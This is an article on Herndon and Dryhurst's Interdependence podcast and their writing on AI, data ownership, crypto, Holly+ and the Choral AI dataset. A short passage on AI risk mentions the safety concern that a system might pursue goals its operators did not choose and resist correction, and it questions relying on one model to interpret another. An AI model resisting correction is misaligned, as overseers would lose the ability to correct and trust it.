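# The Interdependence podcast and Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's writing on AI, data and culture

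## The podcast, its hosts and the idea behind its name

*Interdependence* is a podcast by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, married musicians and artists based in Berlin. Its public feed has 97 episodes, from May 2020 to September 2023. Most are conversations of an hour or two with one guest or team, such as an AI researcher, a novelist, a musicians' union or the founders of a crypto company. The name reflects the hosts' view that artists depend on shared institutions, tools and audiences, and should organise accordingly instead of each trying to get by alone. They first argued this about record labels, clubs and streaming services, and later about artificial intelligence.

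Herndon is a composer and singer with a doctorate from Stanford. Dryhurst has toured as a musician since he was 17. He has also taught at New York University's Clive Davis Institute and sat on the board of Resonate, a co-operative streaming service. In *On redesigning the system* (2019), he told Tom Krell that the two made their living mainly from playing shows, along with some commissions from art spaces and his teaching.

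In 2019 Herndon released the album *PROTO*, which she and Dryhurst made with a model they called Spawn. A *model* here is a program made by machine learning, in which software adjusts itself to a large set of examples, called *training data*, until it can produce new sound, images or text of the same kind without anyone writing rules for it. Spawn's training data were recordings of singers whom Herndon and Dryhurst had recruited, so the couple had to work out whose voices should go into a model, and on what terms, several years before most musicians had reason to think about it.

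They launched the podcast at the start of May 2020. Their first guest was Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian critic of the technology industry who publishes The Syllabus, a weekly selection of readings. They discussed technological fixes for the COVID-19 pandemic and better ways of finding information online. Listeners could pay through Patreon, a subscription site for artists and writers. Crack Magazine (2020) described two tiers, one at €5 a month for all episodes and progress reports, and one at €20 for professionals who expected to profit from the conversations. The money also went towards the couple's project studio, according to The Quietus' *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst Launch Podcast*.

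People who did not pay heard episodes later and sometimes heard less of them. In their description of the *Interdependence* feed, Herndon and Dryhurst promise weekly episodes to patrons and "Channel holders" and a delayed feed to everyone else. The notes to the fourth episode offer patrons the full recording, and one listener complained in a review of *Interdependence* on Apple Podcasts that the free "precariat version" broke off in the middle of an argument about class war. Some recordings may never have reached the public. The episode numbers run to 98 but skip 15, and the feed does not include a live conversation at the Unsound festival in Kraków in October 2021, which Unsound billed as an "eventual podcast" in *Interdependence IRL*. The last public episode dates from 10 September 2023, and My Podcast Data's *Interdependence* page still showed 97 episodes in June 2026. It is unclear whether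 patrons received anything after September 2023, since there is no public list of patron-only releases.

### The case against independence

The word "interdependence" came into circulation in music a year before the podcast. The Liverpool musician and writer Jon Davies used it as the title of an essay on mental health for the CTM festival at the beginning of 2019. He meant care among people who share a dancefloor. In Fact's *Interdependence, or how I learned to love again on the dancefloor* (2019), Davies recalls picking the term "with very little understanding of its origin" while Dryhurst, by coincidence, was starting to apply it to the structure and economics of the music industry.

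Dryhurst set out his version of the idea in the Guardian in April 2019, in an article since reposted on the site youmewe. It starts with three closures. Red Bull Music Academy, which had paid for workshops, visas, a radio station and a magazine for 20 years, was about to shut. The British webzine Drowned in Sound was ending its editorial work after 21 years. Berlin Community Radio, home to more than 100 artist-led shows, had gone off air in February. Dryhurst's premise is that difficult music exists because of institutions like these, along with small labels, promoters and production services, and that musicians who call themselves independent have always relied on them.

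Dryhurst gave Krell his fullest explanation of what such institutions do. Groups of hobbyists, obsessed with a particular musical legacy, used to show small labels what was worth releasing, and the labels' choices guided venues and festivals. Labels, clubs and magazines kept some of the money and reputation that their scene had earned, and could use both to support whoever came next. On a streaming platform, each musician uploads alone and competes with everybody else for a place in the ranking. These musicians have achieved full "independence", but independent people "don't have much collective bargaining power".

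From there Dryhurst argues that independence produces a worse kind of dependence. He borrows a comparison from Liz Pelly, a journalist who has written for years about Spotify. As Fact summarises it, a musician on Spotify resembles an Uber driver, formally self-employed but in practice bound by terms that the company sets. Anyone can release music, but the tracks that earn money are made to suit streaming and backed by paid publicity. Musicians make up the shortfall by working for brands such as Red Bull. Dryhurst considered the Academy the best case of corporate money with hardly any conditions, but one company could still decide to end it.

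People at the top of the music business benefit from this. A star can send scouts to find out what unknown musicians are doing, hire producers to assemble the best of it and keep the proceeds. Dryhurst calls this a "trickle-up ideas economy". He sees the same pattern among his friends. A DJ is paid to select and play other people's tracks at a time when hardly anyone buys records, so the people who made the tracks get nothing.

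Dryhurst traces the habit of repackaging material without credit to the design of the web. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", wanted every quotation to stay linked to its source, so that an author could follow a text wherever it went. Tim Berners-Lee's simpler web won instead, and it let people reuse material without crediting the source. Dryhurst had already built a small remedy called Saga, a hosting service that, as Breaker described it, let creators overlay text on their images depending on where online the images ended up. The complaint about lost attribution predates the couple's arguments about training data and applies there with little change.

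Dryhurst's argument is persuasive about why single musicians bargain badly, but less so about why the institutions closed, because he offers examples and no figures on musicians' incomes or on how many labels and venues opened in the same years. His best example is partly a guess. When Apple Music planned to pay artists nothing during subscribers' three-month free trial, the press credited Taylor Swift with getting the company to reverse the plan. Dryhurst thinks it "far more likely" that a consortium of independent labels did it by threatening to withdraw their catalogues. If he is right, the example strengthens his case, since the labels won by acting as a bloc.

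### What shared institutions would change

The Guardian article proposes that music scenes copy the "Cleveland model", a network of worker-owned co-operatives that support one another, which the English city of Preston has also tried. Instead of paying for files they can already hear for free, listeners would become members of an international network of venues, labels, publications and studios. Brands would negotiate with the network and fund its spaces instead of paying individual artists as they do now. In a list headed *Interdependent Music vs Independent Music*, Dryhurst adds smaller rules: artists keep their own contacts with supporters, credit and pay their collaborators, and DJs pay the producers whose music they use. He labels one column "20th century kitsch individualism" and the other "21st century democratic socialism".

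He calls such rules *protocols*, meaning any settled way of doing things, whether or not software enforces it. He presented a "protocol of interdependence" for clubs and music payments at Unsound's *Interdependent Music* talk in October 2019. The following month, at HKW, a public arts centre in Berlin, he and Herndon announced research into co-operative organisation, jointly managed spaces and equal pay in the electronic club scene. HKW's *Interdependent Music* (2019) promised results for autumn 2020.

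The most concrete of these ideas is a club owned by its audience. In a reading list for the FIBER festival, Dryhurst (2020) pointed to the NorthEast Investment Cooperative in Minneapolis, whose members pool savings to buy buildings, rent them to small businesses, vote on what to do next and share the returns. He asked why fans of a particular kind of music around the world could not buy a venue for it in the same way. A building keeps its value and gives the scene somewhere to meet, while a track earns a fraction of a cent per stream.

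Dryhurst looked to blockchains to put this idea into practice. Blockchains are ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls them. A *token* is a tradable unit recorded on such a ledger. The projects that Herndon and Dryhurst discuss use tokens to sell artworks or to give holders a stake or a vote. A *DAO*, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that uses rules written on a blockchain to hold money and vote on how to use it. Dryhurst's example was Moloch DAO. By his account, it held more than a million dollars and had given $300,000 the year before to projects that served Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. He expected record labels and magazines to take this form soon. Around 2021 *web3* became the common name for internet services built on blockchains and tokens, as opposed to the "web 2.0" of Facebook and Spotify.

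Krell raised an early objection, telling Dryhurst that giving up on the platforms leaves musicians with nowhere else to go and is dangerous advice for people already close to despair. Dryhurst conceded most of this. He said that someone who leaves the Facebook group may find no meeting place left in the city either, and that he and Herndon were well placed to experiment because they lived in Berlin and had an income.

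The philosopher Robin James went further in Real Life's *The Labor Beat*, an essay that appeared shortly before the podcast began. James argues that Dryhurst, Herndon and Davies write as if noticing dependence led to treating people well, when dependence is what makes exploitation possible. Rock and roll depended on black women guitarists such as Sister Rosetta Tharpe, who long went without recognition. Gregory Coleman, who played the drum break sampled on many dance records, died in poverty. James also objects to the proposed remedies of paying each contributor for a share and treating a voice as something its singer owns, because they turn relations between people into private property again. James would rather have communities share responsibility for one another.

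The first charge fits the Guardian article, where labels and promoters appear only as helpers. It fits Dryhurst's interview with Krell less well, since he calls much of DJing exploitative and says he would rather criticise the independent scene than the major labels. Electronic Beats' *Strength in Numbers*, from June 2020, answers James by blaming the corporations around music, not the bonds between artists. That reply works for Spotify but not for the DJs, who are the producers' peers. The charge about property is harder to answer, because nearly everything Dryhurst proposes gives people some form of ownership, whether a share in a club, a token or a payment per use. James does accept fair pay as a "necessary" bandage, and a musician behind on the rent may not care about the rest of the argument.

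The same article raises a concern closer to the hosts' later interests. Musicians already lend each other equipment, teach each other and share contacts for free, and a platform that records and rewards these favours may turn them into another market, even if its design is egalitarian. The article describes organised labour as more promising, but acknowledges that unions are a poor fit for music, because a musician who releases a record can be owner, boss and worker at once, and a musicians' strike does not cause shortages in shops.

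The hosts covered both routes in the podcast's first year. Pelly came on in May 2020 to discuss whether "independent" was still a useful term in music, which sounds streaming services favour, and what Spotify's exclusive deal with the podcaster Joe Rogan might mean for musicians. A month later the songwriter Tom Gray argued for "user-centric" payment, in which each subscriber's fee goes to the artists that subscriber has played. Under the usual system, a service pools its subscription money and divides it by each artist's share of all plays, so a subscriber who listens only to obscure bands still pays mostly for stars. In December the hosts spoke with the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers, founded that spring, and went through its demands one by one. By then the union's petition for better terms from Spotify had passed 20,000 signatures.

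Bruce Sterling, a founding author of cyberpunk science fiction, disputed the podcast's name in an episode recorded in September 2020. According to the show notes, the episode ended in "a fiery debate about the merits and pitfalls" of calling the podcast *Interdependence*. The notes do not include Sterling's reasons.

### From streaming to tokens to AI

The episode lists in Play Podcasts' *Interdependence* and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Interdependence* show which subjects the hosts covered over time. The table counts each of the 97 episodes once, under the first subject mentioned in its title or notes. "Crypto" includes tokens, DAOs and web3, and "music economy" includes streaming, clubs and musicians' pay. A few episodes could go in either of two rows.

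| Main subject | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| Crypto | 3 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 29 |
| Music economy | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Other | 12 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| All | 25 | 36 | 28 | 8 | 97 |

The largest group of episodes is miscellaneous and includes ones on basic income, nuclear power, the CIA's funding of art and Hildegard of Bingen. Among the rest, the economics of music was the most common subject in 2020, then nearly disappeared as crypto replaced it. Crypto was the main subject of 14 of the 16 episodes from January to July 2022, and the guests included people from a music archive on a blockchain, a "headless" band and a research group turning itself into a DAO.

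The hosts were not neutral about this. In July 2022 they disclosed that they had invested a small sum in Sound.xyz, a music start-up whose founder was that week's guest. But they also invited doubters, among them Brett Scott, who defends cash, and Kyle McDonald, an artist who had calculated Ethereum's carbon emissions.

The podcast turned to AI in August 2022. Its episode on 9 August featured Emad Mostaque, whose company was about to release the image generator Stable Diffusion. Of the 20 public episodes from that month on, 12 were mainly about AI and one was mainly about crypto. By November, Herndon and Dryhurst were attributing a gap in the schedule partly to the work of founding Spawning, an organisation that deals with consent for training data.

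The podcast had covered AI from the start, though. In the second episode, in May 2020, the hosts spoke with François Pachet, who ran a research laboratory at Spotify, and the composer Benoit Carré about how machine learning would affect authorship and ownership. In the episode notes, they promised to keep returning to such researchers because, they said, economic upheavals tend to reach music before other trades.

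## Conversations about what AI is and who controls it

On 3 March 2021 Herndon and Dryhurst recorded an episode with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Tang's policy is to publish official conversations, and the full transcript is on a Taiwanese government website, which the hosts linked to in the Play Podcasts listing. Readers can see what the hosts asked and what they left unchallenged. The other episodes in this section have only show notes, which list the subjects discussed but not who argued what.

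### Audrey Tang and "collaborative learning"

Tang is a programmer who worked on the technical side of the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 occupation of Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. At the start of this episode, the hosts asked Tang to read a job description Tang had written as a poem. Each line replaces a phrase from the technology industry with a more sociable one, so "user experience" becomes "human experience". The line on AI is "When we see machine learning, let's make it collaborative learning". The last line is about the *singularity*, the supposed moment when machine intelligence outgrows human understanding and control. Tang tells people who think it is near that "the plurality is here".

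The hosts called the poem beautiful and moved on to Tang's biography. Tang never defined collaborative learning, and nobody asked about it again. Tang's later examples come closest to defining it. In them, people pool what they know through software they control, and the state acts on the result. None of the examples depends on a machine-learning model.

One was PTT, a forum that students at National Taiwan University set up in 1995 and that still runs on Taiwan's academic network. On 31 December 2019, a young doctor shared a warning there from Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, about seven new cases of SARS at a seafood market. Other users assessed the message and voted it up, and at midnight Taiwan began health inspections of every flight from Wuhan. Tang attributed this response to the forum's ownership. PTT has no advertisers or shareholders, its code is open and its users govern it, so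 in Tang's view they focus on what matters socially.

The other was a map of places that still had surgical masks, which a programmer made early in the pandemic. It became so popular that within about a day he owed Google $20,000 for the use of its location data. He asked for help from g0v ("gov zero"), a community of volunteers who build alternative versions of government services. Tang took the idea to the premier and persuaded Google to waive the bill. After three days of intensive work, more than 6,000 pharmacies were reporting their stock as they sold it. Volunteers built over a hundred applications on the data, including voice assistants for people who cannot see a map. Anyone in a queue could check that the figures were accurate by watching the count fall as the customers ahead bought masks.

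The hosts were full of admiration. They had been in Taiwan for the January 2020 election and had watched people count ballots in public. One of them said they had learned to see mixtures of technology and democracy as a "technocratic imposition", and that Taiwan had felt like another planet. They pointed out that German health offices were delaying vaccinations by communicating by fax. They did not ask how many of PTT's warnings turn out to be false, or why other forums without advertisers fill up with rumours.

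They pressed harder on voting. In Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, members of the public choose among more than 200 projects by *quadratic voting*. Each voter gets 99 tokens, and casting *n* votes for the same project takes *n*² tokens, so two votes take 4 and nine take 81. Ten would take 100, so a voter who gives a favourite the maximum of nine has 18 tokens left and a reason to look at other projects.

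A host asked whether this could work for electing people. Tang thought not yet, because voters can collude, and someone who games an election needs to succeed only once to gain control over the rules. If two voters each back only their own project, each project can get nine votes. If they collude, each voter can give seven votes to each project for 98 tokens, and each project gets 14. When the host asked how to prevent this, Tang said "We don't", and added that some mutual promotion is healthy when projects complement each other, which the host accepted.

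Herndon brought up machine learning. She said that she and Dryhurst often remark that anything recorded can enter a "machine legible training canon", and asked how people talk when they know the future is listening. Tang, whose meetings as a minister go on the public record, answered in terms of human listeners, saying that visitors stop proposing things that would help them but harm the next generation, because it would look bad later. When the hosts asked about Tang's poems in programming languages, Tang talked instead about a Taiwanese poem and about values that will still make sense in seven generations. The episode contains little discussion of the "poetry for machines" mentioned in its title.

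The passage on votes for non-human entities is about forests and rivers. A host mentioned terra0, a Berlin project to let a forest track its own health through sensors and negotiate with people who want to cut it down. Tang said that giving such entities votes would be a good first step. Tang's model was the company, a legal person that acts through human representatives and can sue for damages. When the host asked whether Taiwan was considering this, Tang said "Oh, definitely", but the examples were tokens for tree-planting and an artwork that displays the health of real trees on electronic paper, neither of which gives a tree a vote. Nobody asked who would choose the forest's representative, although that person would hold the actual power, and nobody extended the idea to AI systems.

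The longest disagreement was about identity. In Mexico, the hosts had heard about cartels assassinating ministers who opposed them. One host wondered whether an official could work behind a digital avatar using *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The public could then trust the avatar's credentials without knowing the official's identity. Tang preferred to let people reuse Tang's words freely. Tang's transcripts are free of copyright, and the Japanese hip-hop group Dos Monos had sampled a Tang interview, without needing permission, for a track with a machine-generated video. Tang called this "assassination proof" because a meme outlives the person. The host twice returned to the official in danger. Tang agreed that people facing a stronger power need protection, but recommended a lasting pseudonym over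 anonymity because trust depends on a continuous identity.

The host was right to persist. A minister with an official record loses little by giving up control of their words and likeness, but a singer may earn her living from her voice. The hosts did not bring up the singer's case, although they released a public model of Herndon's voice four months later.

### Builders, a critic and writers on other minds

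Developers of musical AI came on *Interdependence* to discuss tools that musicians could use. Jesse Engel, who appeared in May 2020, was creative lead of Magenta, an open-source Google project that explores machine learning "as a tool in the creative process", according to the hosts' notes. A tool raises few problems of authorship while its user supplies the music. Jukebox, which OpenAI had just released, was a harder case because it generates songs in the manner of known artists. The episode also covered Jukebox and the "puppeteering" of living singers' voices and styles.

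Two weeks earlier, with the Pachet and Carré episode, the hosts had recommended a track "featuring Pete Seeger", who had died in 2014. The AI music group Dadabots were the guests in January 2023, and the hosts say in the notes that they debated "the coming obsolescence of human artists". Three months before that, according to the notes to another episode, Dryhurst had explained why stories about replacing artists "can veer on the absurd", and he had probably not changed his mind.

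Kate Crawford, who founded the AI Now Institute and studies the politics of data systems, appeared on the podcast in June 2020. Her project *Anatomy of AI* traces the people and materials needed to make an Amazon Echo speaker work. She and the hosts also discussed the growing power of platform companies and *predictive policing*, in which police use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. On this view, AI is a system that draws on labour, minerals and data and concentrates the benefits. If so, it matters that Google owns Magenta, however freely it shares the code. The economist Glen Weyl had appeared two weeks before Crawford to discuss his essay calling AI "an ideology, not a technology".

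Other guests questioned whether human intelligence is the right standard. K Allado-McDowell, who had set up Google AI's programme for artists, wrote the book *Pharmako-AI* with GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in 2020. The hosts billed GPT-3 as the second guest on Allado-McDowell's February 2021 episode and described the subject as "creating with an inhuman (and a human)". They had already talked to GPT-3 at the end of their episode with Bruce Sterling. Allado-McDowell returned for *Air Age Blueprint, machine sentience and interspecies comms with K Allado-McDowell* (2023), a live recording about AI sentience and using machine learning to communicate with other species.

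Anil Bawa-Cavia, whom the hosts call one of their favourite thinkers on AI, came on the podcast in August 2022 to discuss reason and computation, including whether recent advances in deep learning require a break with traditional ideas of intelligence. James Bridle, whose book *Ways of Being* is about non-human intelligence, talked that November about how animals sense and co-operate. Both guests raised challenges to human-centred ideas, which Bawa-Cavia drew from computation and Bridle largely from living things.

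In an episode released in February 2021, Jason Edward Lewis and Suzanne Kite of the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group discussed "AI elders" and what various Indigenous groups can teach about communicating with non-human intelligences. They also discussed the conflict between the ideal of free information and self-determination, which affects the builders too. If a community has the right to decide who may use its knowledge, open code and open data are not automatically good. When the hosts cited this conversation to Tang eight days after its release, they mentioned only respect for the non-human and left out the conflict over information, which bears directly on Tang's practice of giving up copyright.

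### "Collective intelligence"

In November 2018, before the podcast began, Herndon wrote on Twitter that AI was a "deceptive, over abused term" and that "collective intelligence" was more useful, according to Jacobin's *Holly Herndon's Revolutionary AI Music* (2024). She explained on The Ezra Klein Show's *'Artificial Intelligence?' No, Collective Intelligence* (2024) that a model is "aggregate human intelligence" because people produced what it learned from. In music, that means people doing difficult things with their bodies, and she said a name that leaves them out does them a disservice.

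For example, Herndon read text aloud and sang for one version of Spawn, the model on *PROTO*, and her voice became "Spawn's entire universe", as she put it in Goethe-Institut's *I see machine learning along a continuum*. She and Dryhurst then used *timbre transfer*, in which a model learns the character of one sound and applies it to a performance of another. For the track "Godmother", they fed Spawn percussion by the producer Jlin, and Spawn rendered it in Herndon's voice, so Herndon could name the people who supplied both the rhythm and the voice. The result resembles strange beatboxing.

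She also calls AI a "coordination technology" and places it in the same lineage as group singing. Another example is a steady techno beat, which a room full of strangers can follow together. After a *PROTO* concert in New York, someone told her they had enjoyed it but could not see what it had to do with AI. She took this as the biggest possible compliment, because she had wanted the audience to notice the singers behind the model.

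This gives Herndon an answer to whether AI is a tool or a collaborator. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, she rejects the phrase "alien collaborator" and says AI lets her "aggregate and organize human collaborators". She is therefore collaborating with the people in the training data rather than with the AI. She shares Crawford's interest in what AI is made from, but her definition leaves out hardware and the labour of building it.

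Ezra Klein pointed out that AI companies make almost the same argument. They say that artists have always absorbed earlier work, so a model that does the same owes nobody anything. Herndon replied that a model differs from ordinary influence because it lets one person perform as another, and that she wanted a middle ground between free use of everything and strict control. Her position is reasonable, but it does not follow from the term "collective intelligence". If a model is made of everyone's work, one can conclude either that everyone should be paid or that nobody can claim it.

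The definition also works less well for protein-folding models, which Dryhurst himself brings up, than for Spawn, which learned from a few voices. Much of the data that protein-folding models learn from consists of measurements of molecules. People made those measurements, but the models don't learn a human skill from them.

Herndon's own language has also loosened. In Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*, she still calls AI "just collective intelligence", but she also says it may force people to see themselves as "maybe not the only creative actors in the universe". In late 2025 she told Mackay, in *Artificial Means Human-made*, that she did not think of AI as "some kind of alien other", and later in the same interview she spoke of collaborating with "these other brains". The two ideas are compatible, since something made from human work can still behave in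 ways that none of its sources intended. But if it does, we can't predict much about its behavior from knowing that it came from us.

### Robot overlords and unaccountable companies

Herndon's clearest statement on AI risk dates from November 2019. The musician Grimes had said on a science podcast that artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person in every area, could bring "the end of art, human art". Another musician, Zola Jesus, called Grimes "the voice of silicon fascist privilege" (Fact, 2019). Herndon answered both in an essay on Twitter. "I'm not worried about robot overlords," she wrote, as quoted by Exclaim!. She worried about "democratically unaccountable transnational companies" training people to understand culture the way a machine does. She thought AI would probably not replace musicians outright, and compared it to the drum machine, which she said "didn't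 replace *great* drummers" (Resident Advisor, 2019).

The podcast's subjects reflect the same priorities. Authorship and ownership are recurring subjects, from the second episode in May 2020 to one on the law of AI training in May 2023. The power of large companies is a theme of both the streaming episodes and Crawford's. None of the 97 episodes is mainly about losing control of AI systems, though two come close. In July 2021 the novelist Daniel Suarez discussed *Daemon*, in which a dead game developer's AI starts re-ordering the world, but the hosts' notes focus more on the book's influence on Ethereum. In December 2021 a conversation with Scott Moore about paying open-source programmers digressed into why good precedents might matter before "rapid onset AI".

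The episodes may contain more discussion than the notes show. Some notes are only a title and a few links, and those for the Tang episode don't indicate that Tang's poem mentions the singularity. Timing also matters, because only nine public episodes came out after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and the feed had almost stopped by the time AI risk became a common topic in the news.

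Dryhurst has since been wary of alarm in general. He told Mackay that worries about chatbots' false statements and about "AI psychosis", delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot, have "some legitimacy". But he sees a moral panic around AI models and thinks it makes people conservative. Ten years ago, he said, progressives would have found it controversial to defend copyright, and now they are supposed to side with Getty Images. Sleek's *Who Shapes Culture?* reports that he does not think it wrong to ask whether AI will replace artists or is inherently authoritarian, but rarely finds these the most interesting questions. On The Culture Journalist, in *Opinionated software*, he discussed the panic over "slop", bans on AI music and the importance of open models.

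Herndon came closer to the subject of control in the Mackay interview. She recalled a documentary in which a banker explains that his colleagues did not stop the subprime mortgage crisis because they did not understand it. She said that complicated systems can spiral until "there's no one driving the car", and that people already live with such systems. Her example illustrates complexity and poor oversight, but not another concern of AI safety researchers, that a system might pursue goals its operators did not choose and resist correction.

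Dryhurst suggests using other AI models to interpret how a model "thinks". He doubts that people can do this themselves, but expects that models will soon be able to do it for them and summarize the results fairly accurately. This could work if people can test the summaries independently. Otherwise, they would be relying on a second model that they understand no better than the first.

The couple would also like to hand more over to AI. In Scientific American, Herndon hopes that software agents will filter the internet for people, leaving them free to meet in person. She mentions developer friends who supervise several coding agents while cooking or hiking with a toddler. Delegating more to agents makes her question about who is driving more pressing, but she does not return to it there.

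## Proposals for owning models and data in common

Herndon calls AI "collective intelligence". If she is right, the people whose work went into a model would seem to have a claim to own it. She came close to saying so in October 2024, when she told Art Basel that models are "collective accomplishments that require experiments in collective ownership and compensation".

Common ownership of AI models needs a justification beyond their being a collective accomplishment. The English language is a collective accomplishment too, and nobody owns it or charges for it. Thousands of people contribute to a car, and most of them get wages but no shares. The further reason could be fairness, because companies took particular works without paying and now compete with the people who made them. It could also be power, because whoever owns a model decides what it does. These reasons call for different remedies,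 since payment could settle the complaint about fairness but leave the companies in control of the models.

Ezra Klein said on The Ezra Klein Show that Meta had trained its AI on pirated books, probably including his, and that he wanted money for it but did not want to be left out. He was asking for a share of the income without a veto. Ownership usually combines these two rights with a third, a vote on how the arrangement works, and a shared scheme can give each right to different people.

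Klein also asked Herndon how collective ownership might work. She said it "should not be a one size fits all solution". Streaming services pay for all music by the play, which suits pop but not experimental music, where one hearing may be enough to get the idea. She would prefer a payment closer to a cinema ticket for such work.

### Where the hosts found the idea

In the podcast's first two years, Herndon and Dryhurst talked to people who design ways of sharing ownership. One was Glen Weyl, whose ideas inspired the RadicalxChange Foundation. The notes to his June 2020 episode link to a paper on "data dignity", the idea that companies should pay people for their data, and mention a move from corporations to "stakeholder democracies".

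That November the hosts spoke with two people from Zora, which builds tools for artists to issue tokens. The musician RAC was about to release one, and the hosts described the aim as artists and audiences "owning a stake in the value they interdependently create". Three weeks later they spoke with the media scholar Nathan Schneider about platform co-operatives, which are online services owned by their workers or users. Schneider coined the phrase "exit to community" for when a start-up's founders hand it over to its users instead of selling it to a bigger company.

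A traditional co-operative gives each member one vote, however much money they put in. Tokens usually give more votes to people who hold more of them, and holders can often sell them to strangers. If a club's audience owns it through tokens, control may pass to whoever pays most instead of staying with the regulars, as it would in a co-operative.

Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol, a project for trading data on a blockchain, was a guest on Interdependence in October 2021. The hosts wrote in the notes that he had been "very influential to our thinking". One subject was *data unions*, which pool their members' data and sell access to it as a single supplier. Members have more power to refuse a bad offer together than alone, because a buyer hardly notices if one person's data is missing.

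Scott Moore's episode that December was about Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source programmers. The notes describe a culture shock between the free software ideals of the late 20th century and new proposals to pay developers, and compare it to arguments in art and music. They don't explain why good precedents matter before "rapid onset AI", but a plausible reason is that if AI disrupts paid work quickly, governments and companies will extend existing arrangements because they won't have time to invent better ones.

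### Holly+

The couple set their own first precedent with Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice that they opened to the public in July 2021. Users upload a recording to a website and get it back in her voice. Never Before Heard Sounds, a new company making AI music tools, developed this version and came on the podcast the same week to discuss it and "the inevitable model economy". Herndon told Obrist and Denny (2023), in *Holly Herndon*, that this version was trained on processed recordings of her voice and sounds like a choir. Voctro Labs in Barcelona later built a version from her natural singing voice, which singers can perform through live.

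Anyone can use the model, and artists keep what they make with it. The DAO is involved only when they want official approval. According to the terms on the Holly+ auction site, artists submit works and the DAO chooses which to accept. The site then auctions each accepted work as an *NFT*, a token that stands for a single item. The artist gets 50% of the profit, the DAO's treasury gets 40% for new tools, and Herndon gets 10% for the use of her likeness.

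If a work sells for 1,000 euros and there are no costs to deduct, the artist gets 500 euros, the treasury 400 and Herndon 100. If the buyer resells it for 1,000 euros, a 10% royalty is split in the same way, so the artist gets another 50 euros, the treasury 40 and Herndon 10.

Accounts of the split differ. Vice reported at the launch that the 40% would go to the DAO's members, but under the auction terms it pays for tools, so members get a vote but no personal income. Dryhurst told Art Basel in 2024 that the protocol shared profits "from any media created with her voice" equally with Herndon. The auction terms are narrower, so someone who puts a Holly+ song on an album owes Herndon no money. Crediting Holly+ is optional.

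Herndon chose who would receive voting tokens. She told Vice that they would go to friends, family, supporters and contributing artists, with no public sale, because voters needed to "understand who I am and what I represent". Falling Walls' *Holly Herndon* put the number of people with a say in the hundreds. This keeps strangers from buying control of her voice, but even people who use the model every day have no automatic right to vote.

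The DAO's control over use is also limited. The Fader (2021) reported that it would hold the tool's intellectual property, but Dryhurst points out that nobody can copyright a voice. Other laws apply if someone passes off a recording as Herndon's. In practice, the DAO's approval works like a trademark. The DAO can't remove an offensive song from the internet, but listeners who check can find out whether it approved the song.

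The first items for sale were two models, one of Herndon's speaking voice and one of her raw singing voice. Herndon told Klein in May 2024 that the project had sold some works and made "a small profit", enough to keep building tools. There are no published figures for prices or for how many submissions the DAO accepted, and it is unclear whether the DAO still votes on anything. Dryhurst mentioned the Holly+ contract to Bauman (2025), in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia*, as something other people could copy and adapt.

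Holly+ showed that an artist can give away a voice model and still earn something. It is a weaker test of common ownership, because all the recordings came from Herndon. She never had to agree on terms with other contributors, which is difficult when there are many of them.

### The case against crypto

Critics of Holly+ could also object to its use of a blockchain on climate grounds. When the project launched, Ethereum used *proof of work*, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for the right to add entries to the ledger. This consumed a great deal of electricity. The artist Kyle McDonald discussed his estimate of Ethereum's energy use and carbon emissions with the hosts in January 2022. That September, Ethereum switched to *proof of stake*, which selects computers whose owners have locked up money as a deposit, and this eliminated nearly all of its electricity use. The climate objection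 was a good one against NFT sales in 2021 but is weak today.

Other objections still applied after the switch. In 2022 Brett Scott discussed "the naivety of crypto" on the podcast, and David Turner, who writes the music industry newsletter Penny Fractions, explained his scepticism about much of it. The hosts of Money 4 Nothing, a podcast about the music business, debated what the major labels wanted from crypto. The labels' interest matters because a company with a large catalogue and plenty of cash can buy influence in a new system, as it did in the old one, if votes come with tokens and tokens are for sale.

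Cade Diehm of the New Design Congress came on the podcast in May 2021 to urge caution about the security of the decentralised web. Blockchains pose a particular difficulty for voices, because their entries are meant to be permanent and a singer may later want to withdraw a recording. Herndon conceded part of the critics' case in 2023, when she told Obrist that some of web3's ideals had been "lost in the cacophony of money".

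None of this counts against common ownership as such, since a group can share ownership with ordinary contracts. The couple's next scheme did so.

### The Call

For *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024, Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook for training AI. The songs cover every speech sound in English. Fifteen community choirs from across the UK sang them, with eight soloists on separate microphones in the middle of each choir. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* describes the resulting 483 recordings. Researchers from IRCAM, a French institute for music research, and engineers from Stability AI helped train models on them.

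The couple said the choirs would govern the recordings through a data trust, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people who supplied it. The body that exists is looser than that, and Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "trust" in quotation marks. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "Trusted Data Intermediary". The intermediary consists of Serpentine curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, and a Serpentine company is its legal entity. The singers sign an agreement with it covering permitted uses, credit and payment, and soloists can authorise it to exercise their data protection rights.

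The steward, Jennifer Ding, explained the training process to singers on Zoom and then surveyed them. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their recordings, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that openness about data reduces distrust. It may, but the singers had also met the artists. Herndon told Bauman that she drove to the recordings around the UK with her mother and one-year-old. A company that explained its plans just as clearly might not have won the same trust.

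The survey also found that 92% wanted credit for their choir, while only 34% wanted it for themselves. This is good evidence for treating choirs as groups, and a system that only asks each person to opt in or out would not have revealed this preference.

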